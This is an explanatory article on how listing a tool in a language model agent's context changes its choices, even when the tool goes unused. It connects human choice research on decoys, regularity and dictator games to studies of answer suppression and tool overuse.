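# How the availability of a tool changes what language model agents do

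## What a tool is, and what it means for one to be merely available

A large language model is a program trained to continue text, and it can only produce text, so it cannot book a train ticket on its own. Developers let it take actions like this by connecting it to tools. A tool is a function that the model can call by writing a structured request, such as one to search the web, edit a file, or send a message to a person. Developers call this setup an agent when the model works through a task in several steps, calling tools and reading the results.

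An agent usually has more tools than its task requires. For example, a coding assistant may have web search available while it corrects a spelling mistake. The model receives the list of tools as text along with the task, and any of that text can affect what it writes next. An available tool might therefore change the agent's behaviour even when nobody asked the agent to use it, but whether it does, and by how much, has to be measured.

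### How a tool call works

"The model never runs anything on its own," Anthropic tells developers in Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide to building on the company's Claude models. The developer's software does the running, or in some cases the AI company's servers do. What the developer gives the model is a tool definition, a piece of text with the tool's name, a description and the inputs it takes. Here is one for a tool that looks up tides:

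```
{
  "name": "get_tide_times",
  "description": "Returns the times of high and low tide
                  at a named port on a given date.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "port": {"type": "string"},
      "date": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["port", "date"]
  }
}
```

Suppose a user asks when high tide is at Whitby tomorrow. The software sends the model the question together with the definition. The model then writes either an ordinary answer or a call, which consists of the name `get_tide_times` with a port and a date filled in. If the model writes a call, the software runs the lookup and sends back the result along with everything that came before. This repeats until the model writes an answer with no call in it. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same process for the GPT models.

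*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) treats writing text and calling a tool as parts of a single set of actions, from which the model chooses at each step. Adding a tool definition enlarges that set, but the model can still answer in plain text or do nothing.

The model never sees the code behind a tool. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the parts that the common protocols make visible as the name, description and inputs. The *Tool use* guide from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models, calls these the tool's "signature". Until the first result comes back, the model therefore can't distinguish between two tools with the same signature, even if one works and the other returns nonsense.

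Tool definitions go into the model's context, the text it works from at a given moment. OpenAI inserts them into the system message, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. The toolset is all the tools whose definitions are in the context. Some applications have thousands of tools and load a definition only when a search finds it. A tool whose definition hasn't been loaded is not available in the sense used here, because the model has no text about it.

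Before a current model reads the list, its developers have already trained it on long records of tool use. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes generating 161,608 simulated examples for one model, about 1.3 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes mixing agents' working records into the training data well before the final stage. The team then trained a separate version of its largest model on tool use, rewarding it for success, and merged that version with four others. According to *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), technical reports on Qwen3, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and other leading models describe synthetic data as central to this kind of training.

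Training may itself cause needless calls. More immediately for anyone designing an experiment, it makes some tools more familiar to a model than others. Anthropic has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with its own definitions of tools for editing files and running shell commands, and reports that Claude calls these more reliably than a custom tool that does the same job. Adding one of them to a toolset is probably a different intervention from adding a custom tool such as `get_tide_times`.

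### From absent to forced

Developers can make a tool "available" with varying degrees of encouragement to use it. At one end, they only list the tool. At the other, they list it and all but order the model to use it.

| Condition | What changes | For the tide tool |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | No definition in the context | Nothing |
| Neutral description | The definition covers only what the tool does | "Returns the times of high and low tide at a named port." |
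| Description with a condition | The definition adds when to use it | "Use for questions about tides on a particular date." |
| Urging description | The definition presses for use | "The best source on tides. Call it at every opportunity." |
| Instruction | The system prompt asks for use | "Check the tide tool before you answer." |
| Forced call | A software setting leaves no alternative | No wording needed |

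Bare availability is the second row, where the tool is in the toolset and nothing in the prompt or the description tells the model to use it. Further down the table, the text becomes more prescriptive, going from what a tool does to when the model should or must use it. This order doesn't necessarily match how much the text affects the model's behavior, and a description that urges use could well have more effect than a mild instruction.

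Instructions to use tools vary in strength. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* suggests "Use the tools to investigate before responding" as mild encouragement and "Always call a tool first before responding" as a stronger instruction. It also offers a sentence that reduces calls by asking Claude to use its judgment. Sometimes the same prompt contains instructions of different strengths. In one prompt printed in *ToolOPD* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools, the text around the tool list permits calls ("You may call one or more functions"), while the user's message requires them ("All information must be obtained by calling tools"). A study that used such a prompt could show a lot about whether a model follows instructions but very little about how it responds to a tool merely being available.

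The last row works differently from the others. By default, both companies let the model choose whether to call a tool, under a setting named `auto`, but developers can require a call instead. Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that when a call is required, the company's software writes the beginning of the model's reply so that the reply has to continue as a call. A forced call is therefore not evidence of what the model would have chosen. Anthropic's software returns an error if a developer tries to force a call from Claude Mythos Preview or from a Claude model using its thinking mode.

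Most ordinary tools are above the neutral row in strength because of the official advice on how to describe them. Anthropic asks for a description that covers what the tool does and when the model should use it, and OpenAI asks for details on when and how to use it. This is good practice for developers, but it makes it harder for experimenters to isolate the effect of mere availability.

### Why no tool is quite bare

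Even the neutral description gives the model more information than that an option exists. The name `get_tide_times` suggests that the application is about the sea, and perhaps that its users are sailors who want today's tide times rather than an explanation of how the moon causes tides. Renaming the tool `tool_1` and deleting the description would not solve the problem, because the model would then have an unexplained function, which is a stranger situation than the original one.

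Anthropic adds its own system prompt to a request only when the request lists at least one tool. This prompt is 286 tokens long on Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The company describes the assembled prompt as "designed to instruct the model to use the specified tool(s)". So a developer who adds one neutrally worded tool definition also adds a general nudge towards using tools.

With Meta's Llama models, the text accompanying a list of tools can strongly push the model to call one. A sample prompt in Meta's *Llama 3.3* says "you will need to make one or more function/tool calls", then allows for cases where no function fits. A second sample on the same page is milder, giving the format for calls after the words "Should you decide to return the function calls". One template for Llama models, the script that assembles their input, introduces the tool list with a request to "respond with a JSON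 for a function call". In a Hugging Face thread titled *Improve chat template for function calling*, the user depasquale reported that the existing template made the models "nearly always respond with a function call when tools are provided", and proposed wording that makes natural language the normal reply. This is one developer's impression, with no counts to support it. But an experimenter who passes a neutral tool definition through a template like this is testing an instruction, and may well report the result as the effect of availability.

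Bare availability is therefore best understood as a limit that real set-ups approach more or less closely. For each result, it is fair to ask how close the study came.

### The experiment the question calls for

The basic test runs the same model on the same task with the same prompt, first without the tool and then with its definition added. It holds everything else fixed, including the settings that control how random the output is. It then compares what the agent does in each case, not only whether it calls the tool.

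*When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a tool that is merely available. It uses 500 test items in ten fields of knowledge. Each item includes a question that a model should be able to answer from memory but that the field's tool cannot answer. For example, a model has to give the electrical charge of a neutron, and the tool looks up chemical properties. Six models answered with and without the tool, and they were not told to use it or to avoid it.

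If the two conditions differ, the tool is the obvious suspect, but several other things could produce the same difference.

A model given the same prompt twice may give different answers by chance, so a single changed answer proves little. Only repeated runs can show how much a model varies when nothing has changed. Paturi and colleagues ran each item once per condition, which is enough for an average over thousands of trials but too little to say much about any one question. Zeng and colleagues ran each question eight times without tools and eight times with them, which is better. However, they classed a question as simple if the model got it right in at least half of the runs without tools, then used those same runs as the baseline. Some questions met that threshold partly by luck, and those will tend to score lower on any second attempt, with or without tools. A fresh batch of runs without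 tools would show how much of the drop comes from the way the questions were selected.

Researchers can also give the agent an irrelevant tool, such as a currency converter when the question is about tides, to test whether the tool's function matters. If the agent's behaviour shifts as much as it did with the tide tool, the shift comes mainly from having any tools at all and from the text that software adds around them, not from what the particular tool does.

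A tool definition also makes the prompt longer, and extra text might distract a model whatever its content. Replacing the definition with neutral text of equal length controls for this. It is also worth running a second version in which the replacement text describes the harbour's tide tables in ordinary prose. This mentions tides without giving the model anything to call, so it separates the effect of the topic from the effect of having the tool available.

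If an agent already has other tools, a new tool's position in the list can also affect whether the agent uses it. Faghih and colleagues gave models two tools with identical descriptions and inputs. GPT-4.1 used the first correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. For the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 76.7% and zero. They therefore ran every later test in both orders, and anyone who adds a tool to an existing list should vary its position in the same way.

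*Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer set of controls that adds the parts of tool use one at a time. It gave models arithmetic word problems padded with distracting sentences. The model first reasoned in plain text, then had to follow the function-calling format with no tool to call, then got a calculator that returned only a dummy result, and finally got a calculator that worked. The open model Qwen3-32B scored 91.4%, 78.6%, 50.9% and 75.8% on the four versions. The format alone lowered its score by almost 13 points, although the smaller Qwen3-4B lost less than one point at the same step. The further drop with the dummy calculator is harder to interpret, because calling a tool and getting a useless result is different from having a tool and not calling it.

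Another easy control is directly relevant to cases where the agent doesn't use the tool. Developers can keep the tool's definition in the request but set the software to refuse all calls. If the model isn't told about the ban, it receives the same text as before, but no calls go through. Any remaining difference from the condition with no tool cannot come from anything the tool did.

### Direct and indirect effects

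When a family buys a dishwasher, they use it for plates they used to wash by hand. This is the direct effect of owning one. But on some evenings nobody runs the machine, and the plates sometimes stay in the sink, though before the purchase someone would have washed them. The indirect effect is this change in how the family chooses between two options they already had, washing the plates by hand or leaving them, when they don't use the dishwasher.

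The direct effect of adding a tool consists of the agent's calls to it and their consequences, such as the tide lookup, the time the lookup takes, and a wrong answer copied from a faulty table. The indirect effect is a change in how the agent chooses among the actions it already had, in cases where it never calls the new tool. Paturi and colleagues give an example from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. With no tool listed, the model correctly identified an anemometer, the instrument that measures wind speed. With a weather lookup listed, it answered the same question by saying it could only provide weather information, and it made no tool call, so a log of tool calls would not reveal the failure.

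Excluding the runs that contain a call is not enough to measure the indirect effect, because an agent may call a tool mostly on hard questions. The remaining runs would then contain more of the easy ones, and their high success rate would look like a benefit of the tool even if it had done nothing. Comparing results on the same question with and without the tool available removes much of this distortion. Refusing all calls removes the need to exclude runs, but it measures the slightly different effect of a tool's definition on an agent that cannot use the tool.

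## How people choose when an option is added

Long before language models existed, economists and psychologists studied how adding an option changes people's choices among the existing ones. They have precise conditions for when a new option has no effect on those choices, and experiments in which the conditions fail, sometimes because of an option that almost nobody picks. This work expresses the idea of an indirect effect mathematically and suggests what to look for in agents, although people and agents may differ in many ways.

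### Two conditions on an added option

Take an option x in a set of options A, and a larger set B that contains everything in A and something more. Write P(x; A) for the probability that a person picks x when choosing from A. The first condition, regularity, is:

P(x; A) ≥ P(x; B)

In other words, adding an option can lower an existing option's chance of being chosen or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it.

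The second condition is stricter. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that every option i has a fixed positive strength v(i), and that people choose it from a set S with this probability:

P(i; S) = v(i) / (sum of the strengths of all the options in S)

Dividing one option's formula by another's cancels the sum, so the ratio between the two probabilities doesn't depend on what else is in the set. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It implies regularity, because a new option makes the sum larger and so shrinks every old option's probability by the same factor.

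Suppose that 100 people a day buy a drink at a café that sells only tea and coffee, and 60 of them choose tea. Here are three things that might happen when the café adds another drink, with invented numbers:

| Menu | Tea | Coffee | Added drink | Tea drinkers per coffee drinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea and coffee only | 60 | 40 | | 1.5 |
| Lemonade added | 48 | 32 | 20 | 1.5 |
| Decaffeinated coffee added | 60 | 20 | 20 | 3 |
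| Stale coffee added at the same price | 48 | 50 | 2 | 0.96 |

Lemonade takes a fifth of the customers from each of the old drinks, so the ratio stays at 1.5 and both conditions hold. Decaffeinated coffee takes all its customers from ordinary coffee, so the ratio doubles and independence fails. Regularity still holds because neither old drink gained customers. As here, a new option usually takes most from the options it resembles, which psychologists call the similarity hypothesis. In the last row, only two people buy the stale coffee, yet ordinary coffee goes from 40 customers to 50, so both conditions fail.

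Independence is close to a formal statement that an option has no indirect effect. If it holds, the people who don't buy the new drink split between tea and coffee exactly as everyone did before. But a failure of independence doesn't prove that there is an indirect effect. With decaffeinated coffee on the menu, the share of remaining customers who drink tea rises from 60% to 75%. This can happen without anyone changing their mind about tea and ordinary coffee, because some coffee drinkers chose decaf and so left the sample. Hard questions leave the sample in the same way when an agent uses a tool for them.

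If every customer had a fixed ranking of drinks, adding a new drink could only take customers away from the old ones. So when adding a drink, such as stale coffee, leads more customers to choose an old one, it must have changed how at least some of them choose between the drinks they already had.

### Decoys that hardly anyone picks

Regularity is the principle that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. Luce remarked in 1977 that it was the only general property of choice probabilities that experiments had not disconfirmed. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, then found that people can violate it when the added option is clearly worse than one existing option but not another.

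In one study, 153 business students chose among options in six categories: cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, photographic film and television sets. Each option had only two attributes. One beer cost $1.80 for a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50. Another cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70, so there was a case for either. Some students also saw a third beer, which cost $1.80 and had a rating of 40. The first beer dominates the third, meaning that it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The second beer doesn't dominate the third, because it costs more. The third beer is a decoy, and the beer that dominates it is the target.

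The students chose the decoys only about 2% of the time, but the targets' share rose by an average of 9.2 percentage points. For example, one car's share was 44% when students chose between two cars, and 66% in a group whose list also included a decoy that this car dominated. The target's share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons. The average gain was largest for television sets, at 16 points, and smallest for lotteries, at 2.

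The effect was weaker within individuals. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the target's share fell only from 56% to 53%. Huber and colleagues suspect that many students repeated their earlier answers.

The effect also depended on which attribute made the decoy worse than the target. Decoys that were worse on the target's weak attribute, such as quality for the cheap beer, raised the target's share by 13 points. Decoys that were worse on its strong attribute raised it by only 4 points, which was not statistically significant. A beer with a quality rating of 30 worked no better as a decoy than one rated 40, although it should have if decoys work by making the gap between 50 and 70 look smaller. Students may instead have saved effort by comparing only the target and the decoy, which was the only easy comparison on the list.

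Researchers disagree about how far the effect extends beyond such tables of numbers. Frederick, Baskin and Lee (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found it when numbers described every attribute, such as a toaster oven with a durability of 7.2 and an ease of cleaning of 5.5. It usually disappeared when people tasted a drink or judged a hotel room's quality from a photo instead of a number. They questioned whether the effect has much practical significance. The three original authors replied that a decoy can only work on people who notice that another option dominates it and don't already have a firm preference. This is consistent with their first paper, in which they expected dominance to matter less when more options and attributes make it harder to spot.

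Most real choices involve more than three options. Devine et al. (2025) point out that experiments have almost always tested two good options with and without a single decoy, whereas a shopper may face several good options and several inferior ones. An agent with forty tools is in the same position as the shopper. Its options are described in text rather than tasted or shown in photographs, which might make it more susceptible to decoys, but tool definitions seldom rate two tools on the same scale.

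### Adding an option to take money

In a dictator game, one person (the dictator) decides how to divide some money with a stranger, who has no say. Usually more than 60% of dictators give something, and the average gift is about 20% of the money. Many economists took this as a sign that people care about fairness. *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) tested whether dictators would still give if they could also take money from the stranger.

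Every participant received $5, and each dictator had another $5 to divide. In the baseline, dictators could give up to $5, in steps of 50 cents. A second group could also take $1 from the other player. A third group could take up to $5. A fourth group had the same options as the third, but everyone first earned their money in a half-hour job handling mail for a charity.

| Dictator's options | Dictators | Share who gave | Average transfer |
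|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5, or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, with earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

The option to take a single dollar halved the share of givers. List's averages imply that only nine or ten of the 46 dictators took the dollar, so 20 or 21 neither gave nor took. That is about 45% of the group, compared with 29% who gave nothing in the baseline. Adding the option to take seems to have made giving nothing more popular, just as adding stale coffee made ordinary coffee more popular. The groups are too small to be sure of this increase, although the overall fall in giving is statistically significant.

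Dictators who stopped giving didn't necessarily start taking. When the money was earned, 66% neither gave nor took. But when it was a windfall and dictators could take up to $5, the median dictator took $4.50.

Giving nothing is the most selfish choice a dictator can make in the baseline, but it looks quite restrained once taking is possible. List suggests that the new option changes which social norm people think applies and gives them the "moral authority" to give nothing, but says that the experiment can't identify the mechanism. Being allowed to take might instead suggest to dictators that the whole sum is rightfully theirs, but under either explanation the option affects people who don't use it.

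Nicholas Bardsley ran a similar experiment before List did, and published it in 2008. In one version, dictators could give up to seven units of money or take up to two. According to List, the results were qualitatively similar.

### When the list gets long

Adding many options may have effects that adding one does not. The choice overload hypothesis is that a longer list can make people less motivated to choose, or less satisfied with their choice. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) report in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* that some studies found strong overload and others found none, and that more options sometimes made choosing easier.

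Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 63 conditions from 50 experiments, with 5,036 participants in total, and found an average choice overload effect of virtually zero. Results varied considerably between studies. They identified several conditions that may be necessary for overload, but none that is sufficient.

Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman published a critical comment on this work and, in 2015, their own meta-analysis. They argued that choice overload is real but depends on factors such as how hard the options are to compare and how well people know what they want. The two analyses conflict less than they seem to, because harm in some settings and benefit in others can average out to zero.

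The human average therefore doesn't help a developer much in judging whether forty tools are worse than four. That could well depend on how easily the model can tell the tools apart. When overload does make people avoid choosing, they end up with the default, the option that takes effect if they do nothing.

### When the list itself is informative

A chooser may have a good reason to violate regularity, as the economist Amartya Sen argued in 1993. Suppose an acquaintance invites you to tea, and you would rather accept than go home. If the acquaintance instead offers you a choice between tea and cocaine, you may well go home. Adding cocaine, which you don't want, has made you more likely to choose an option you already had. Your preferences are the same as before, but you have learned something about your acquaintance from the offer.

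Huber and colleagues give two other examples, taken from Corbin and Marley's 1974 work, that involve no new information. A diner who never orders the most expensive dish becomes more likely to order it when the restaurant adds one that costs even more. A woman in a small town is choosing between two hats and wants one that nobody else will have. If the shop gets a second copy of one hat, she becomes more likely to buy the other. Both people care about how an option compares with the others available, so adding an option can change what the existing ones are worth to them.

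Some of the dictators in List's experiment may have treated permission to take money as evidence that they had a right to it. They would then be learning from the list of options, like Sen's guest. Others may only have wanted to avoid being as mean as the rules allowed, which is more like the diner's policy.

The students choosing beer are harder to defend, because they already had the price and rating of every beer, and an inferior third beer gave them no new facts about the other two. However, *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) sets out a theory in which a dominated option provides information in favour of the one that dominates it. It applies the same mechanism to the phantom attraction effect, in which a decoy that people can see but can't choose still makes them more likely to choose the target. This effect is probably the closest human parallel to an agent whose software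 lists a tool but refuses every call.

Tests of regularity and independence can show that the option set influenced a choice, but not whether the influence was reasonable. A model that takes the tide tool as a hint about what its users want is using the evidence well. Gemini's failure on the anemometer question when a weather lookup was listed is harder to excuse, since wind is part of the weather.

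### Decoy tests on language models

Several studies have repeated the human experiments with language models. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) applied the 1982 product design to models trained to follow instructions. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) replaced the products with job candidates. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both showed the attraction effect, meaning that the decoy made them more likely to choose the target, but the effect depended on the job and on the decoy's position relative to the other candidates. For example, an initial test of GPT-4 with mechanical engineers found no attraction effect. Candidates whom the models could see but not choose also affected their choices, though less consistently.

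Liu and He (2024) compared models with people on a different task, rating the credibility of information. Decoys influenced both, but affected the models across more conditions and topics. *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) found attraction and its opposite, repulsion, in several GPT models. It also found the similarity effect and the compromise effect, in which an option is chosen more often when it becomes the middle of three. In all of these studies, the models chose between descriptions or rated them, and had no tool to call. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 results also come from models that are now several generations old.

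A language model might seem bound to satisfy independence. It gives each possible next token i a score u(i), and software converts the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / (sum of exp(u(j)/τ) over all tokens j)

Here τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. This is Luce's formula, with exp(u(i)/τ) as the strength. Within one prompt, the ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on their own scores. But adding an option changes the prompt, so the model recomputes all the scores, and the difference between the scores of two old options may change.

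To test whether adding an option changes what language models choose, Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments, each with an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of risk). They then added a third investment with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the others. Both original investments dominate it, so it isn't a decoy for either one in particular, and a consistent chooser should ignore it.

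The models almost always rejected dominated investments, but adding one could change how strongly they preferred one of the original investments to the other. Independence, which tests for this effect, was among the weakest of the six consistency results. The models were more stable in which investment they preferred. If the odds of a model choosing an investment fall from 20 to 1 to 8 to 1, it will still choose that investment about 89% of the time. A similar shift from slightly above even odds would reverse its usual choice. Buchanan and Foster therefore expect the instability to affect choices only when a model is close to indifferent. They tested models that don't reason first and made them answer in a single token, whereas many current agents reason before they act.

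*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) reports the largest test. The researchers made 299,463 calls to Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. The options were labels for short texts, including labels for what a bank's customers wanted. The researchers took the correct label and its strongest rival, added a third label, and measured how the odds between the first two changed. Jev's answers to the same request can vary, so they repeated each request and removed the variation between identical requests.

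In the two main datasets, a label from an unrelated field received at most 0.1% of the probability, but it typically changed the odds between the other two labels by a factor of about 1.2. A paraphrase of the wrong answer changed those odds by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7. Labels that only resembled the wrong answer tended to take probability from it, just as decaffeinated coffee takes customers from ordinary coffee.

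This is the similarity effect, and Rajput and colleagues rejected the prediction of an attraction effect. However, a label has no price or quality rating, so there is no clear sense in which the wrong answer dominated an added label while the correct answer did not. The result therefore has little bearing on decoys of the kind studied in 1982.

Longer lists had larger effects. With 255 options, most of them irrelevant, the odds typically changed by a factor of about 2.8. Jev's accuracy fell from 85.3% with two options to 81.4%. When the researchers asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option, the interference nearly disappeared, but Jev's accuracy was 8.7 percentage points lower than when it saw the options together.

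Two smaller comparisons help explain where the interference comes from. Kev-4B, a model that scores each option on its own, barely changed its odds when the list grew. Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a small open language model that had the whole list in its prompt, typically changed its odds by a factor of two to three. The Qwen result is more relevant to agents because they also have all their tool definitions in the prompt, though Qwen3.5-4B-Base is much weaker than any model people would choose to run an agent.

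PrefGraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, part of the documentation for a software package that analyses choices, describes a test that is more like an agent's work. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, chose from lists of two or three actions in 50 invented cases, such as a support ticket or a job application. For the ticket, the actions included escalating it and replying automatically. The model only named an action, and no software carried it out.

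One job applicant had five years of experience with Python but no computer science degree. Given a choice between putting the application on hold and arranging a phone interview, the model chose the interview. When automatic rejection was added as an option, it chose to put the application on hold. The switch is an example of the compromise effect, because holding had become the middle option, and it also violates regularity.

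PrefGraph's reported counts add up to 37 such reversals across 1,250 lists of three actions, or about 3%, although it calls them frequent in job screening and content moderation. It also calls the inconsistency "structural, not noise", because the model gave mixed answers on only 8 to 12% of lists when it answered each one 20 times with some randomness. But the reversals could all be on those lists, in which case most of them would be close calls. This would agree with what Buchanan and Foster found.

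*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes from the work on Jev that when software picks a tool for each request, adding a tool to the catalogue may change which of the old tools it picks, even for requests unrelated to the new one. This is plausible, but choosing a tool differs from choosing a label in important ways. An agent can answer in plain text without using any tool, and if it does call one, it sees the result and can try something else.

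A direct test would start with two search tools, one fast and one thorough, then add a third that is as slow as the thorough tool but finds less, though still more than the fast one. If the agent then called the thorough tool more often, regularity would have failed in a real toolset.

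## Tools the task does not need

Researchers have looked for the direct and indirect effects of unneeded tools by giving models questions they can answer from memory and a tool that doesn't help. Some models then fail to answer most of the questions, while others still answer all of them.

### Answers that disappear

Paturi and colleagues paired each of their 500 memory questions with a question on the same topic that needs a tool, making 50 pairs for each of ten tools. In one pair, the tool question is about the current weather in Paris, and the memory question is about which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather.

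Without a tool, the six models together answered 98.2% of the memory questions correctly. When the related tool was on the list, with no instruction to use or avoid it, they answered 63.5% correctly. The questions were the same both times, so the models could answer nearly all of them without the tool.

| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, tool listed | Runs with a call | Expected score if every call failed |
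|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 91.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 22.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 80.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 73.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 93.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 83.7% |

General ability doesn't explain the pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the three Gemini models, lost about a third of its answers, while GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, lost almost none. Grok 4.1 Fast called the tool in 16% of runs and still got every question right.

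Scores also varied by topic. Half of the models scored below about 37% on indefinite integrals when they had a tool for definite integrals, and scores on basic geography were nearly as low. The typical score was about 90% for questions on units of measurement and on politics. Paturi and colleagues observe that scores fell most when the tool's function was closest to the question. In every field, though, at least one model answered all 50 questions correctly.

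Flash-Lite's reply to the anemometer question is an example of answer suppression, in which the presence of a related tool stops a model from giving an answer it could otherwise give. A short instruction that tools are optional restores most of the lost answers, which suggests that the model already had the knowledge.

### How much of the fall comes from calls

The last column of the table gives a rough way to separate the direct effect from the indirect one. Flash-Lite made no call in 92.2% of runs, and it would normally get 99.4% of those right. If its calls were spread evenly over the questions and every call led to a wrong answer, it should still score about 92%, but it scored 23.4%.

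The assumption of an even spread isn't essential. Even if every one of Flash-Lite's calls spoiled an otherwise correct answer, calls would lower its score by only 7.8 points. Its score fell by 76 points, so at least 68 of them come from runs without a call. By the same reasoning, runs without a call account for at least 21 of the 40 points that Gemini 2.5 Flash lost, and at least 8 of the 34 that Gemini 2.5 Pro lost.

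The true figures are probably higher than these minimums, because calls don't always end badly, and Grok's never did. Averaged over all six models, the minimum is 16 of the 35 points lost, or nearly half.

Llama 3.3 70B called the tool in 76% of runs. For this model, by contrast, the same calculation predicts a score of about 23%, which is below the 38.0% it achieved. The calls alone could therefore explain the whole drop in its score, and some runs with calls must have ended in correct answers. The indirect effect on Llama could be anything from zero to 24 points, because only 24% of its runs had no call.

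Llama's results on the questions that did need the tool also suggest that its calls were to blame. It called the tool every time on these questions but answered only 35.0% correctly, while the other five models answered between 79% and 99% correctly. Tool calls evidently went badly for Llama in this set-up, whether or not the question required one. Its high call rate may also be partly due to the text around the tool list, since common prompts and templates for Llama models encourage calls.

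Flash-Lite's result also clearly violates regularity, the principle that adding an option can't make an existing one more likely. The existing option here is replying without the correct answer. Flash-Lite did this on 0.6% of the questions when it had no tool. With the tool available, it did this without calling the tool in at least 68.8% of runs.

Paturi and colleagues report no confidence intervals. This hardly matters for the large falls, because chance would rarely move a score based on 500 questions by more than about four points. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether the answers were correct, which might have biased the scores towards the Gemini models, but any such bias would have made their losses look smaller.

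A bigger gap is the lack of a control with an unrelated tool, or with ordinary text in place of the tool definition. Without one, it is hard to say how much of the fall depends on the tool being related to the question, although the differences between topics suggest that relatedness matters. The models are also old for late 2026, as none was released after 2025.

### After an earlier call

In another condition, the conversation began with the question that needed the tool, the model's call, the result and the model's answer, and the memory question came next. Using the tool properly first might make its purpose clearer to the model, or it might lead the model to treat the whole conversation as being about the tool.

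Two models clearly improved. Llama's score rose from 38.0% to 65.2%, while its call rate fell from 76% to 53%. Flash-Lite's score rose from 23.4% to 39.0%, which is still far below its score without a tool. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro each dropped by two or three points, and GPT-OSS and Grok barely changed.

Individual answers changed much more than the totals show. The six models lost 1,056 correct answers when the tool first appeared. After an earlier call, they recovered 410 of these but lost 232 others that had stayed correct when the tool first appeared.

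Paturi and colleagues conclude that an earlier call reduces the problem for the worst-affected models but worsens it for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The conclusion about the Gemini models is doubtful. Flash lost 81 answers and regained 64. If each of those 145 changes were equally likely to go either way, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in six. For Pro, which lost 86 and regained 74, the figure is about one in three. With only one run per question, many of the individual changes could also be chance, because a model that answers a given question in about 60% of attempts will often answer it on one attempt and not on another.

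### Easy and hard problems

Tool overuse means calling a tool when the model could have answered correctly without it. Zeng and colleagues measured it with a Python interpreter, which runs code, on 1,319 primary-school-level maths problems. They classed each problem as easy or hard for each model based on the model's score in eight runs without the tool.

Six leading models called the interpreter almost as often on easy problems as on hard ones, averaging 0.53 calls per easy problem and 0.58 per hard one. A model that used it only when it needed help would call it far more often on hard problems. Four models that their developers had specially trained to reason with tools called it more often overall, but difficulty made nearly as little difference, with 1.42 calls per easy problem and 1.57 per hard one.

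Accuracy appeared to fall on easy problems and rise on hard ones, by an average of 6.8 and 29.6 points respectively for the six leading models. The role of luck in sorting the problems, noted earlier, would produce the same pattern even if the tool did nothing, so the result doesn't establish that tools help with hard problems and get in the way of easy ones.

If a model solves a problem exactly half the time, it has about a 64% chance of solving it in at least four of eight runs, and the problem will then count as easy. The average score in those cases is 61%, so a second set of eight runs will average about 11 points lower, even without a tool. Otherwise, the problem counts as hard, with an average score of 31%, and the second set will average about 19 points higher.

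Putting the two groups back together removes this distortion, because the luck cancels out over the full set of problems. Zeng and colleagues give the size of each group for 15 models, which is enough to do the sum. Here are the results for eight of them, with changes in percentage points:

| Model | Calls per easy problem | Calls per hard problem | Change on easy | Change on hard | Change on all |
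|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −4.3 | +5.8 | −3.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.88 | −11.5 | +51.0 | −2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.98 | 1.26 | −5.1 | +11.1 | −4.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 0.69 | −16.8 | +35.9 | −9.5 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.09 | 0.10 | −5.0 | +28.4 | −2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.92 | −1.6 | +2.2 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.70 | 0.58 | −49.2 | −14.4 | −43.2 |
| SimpleTIR-7B | 1.20 | 1.83 | +7.1 | +33.5 | +10.0 |

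Overall, 13 of the 15 models did worse with the interpreter than without it, though most of the leading models lost only a few points. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell 11.5 points on easy problems but only 2.2 points over the whole set, because the interpreter also helped it with problems it had been getting wrong.

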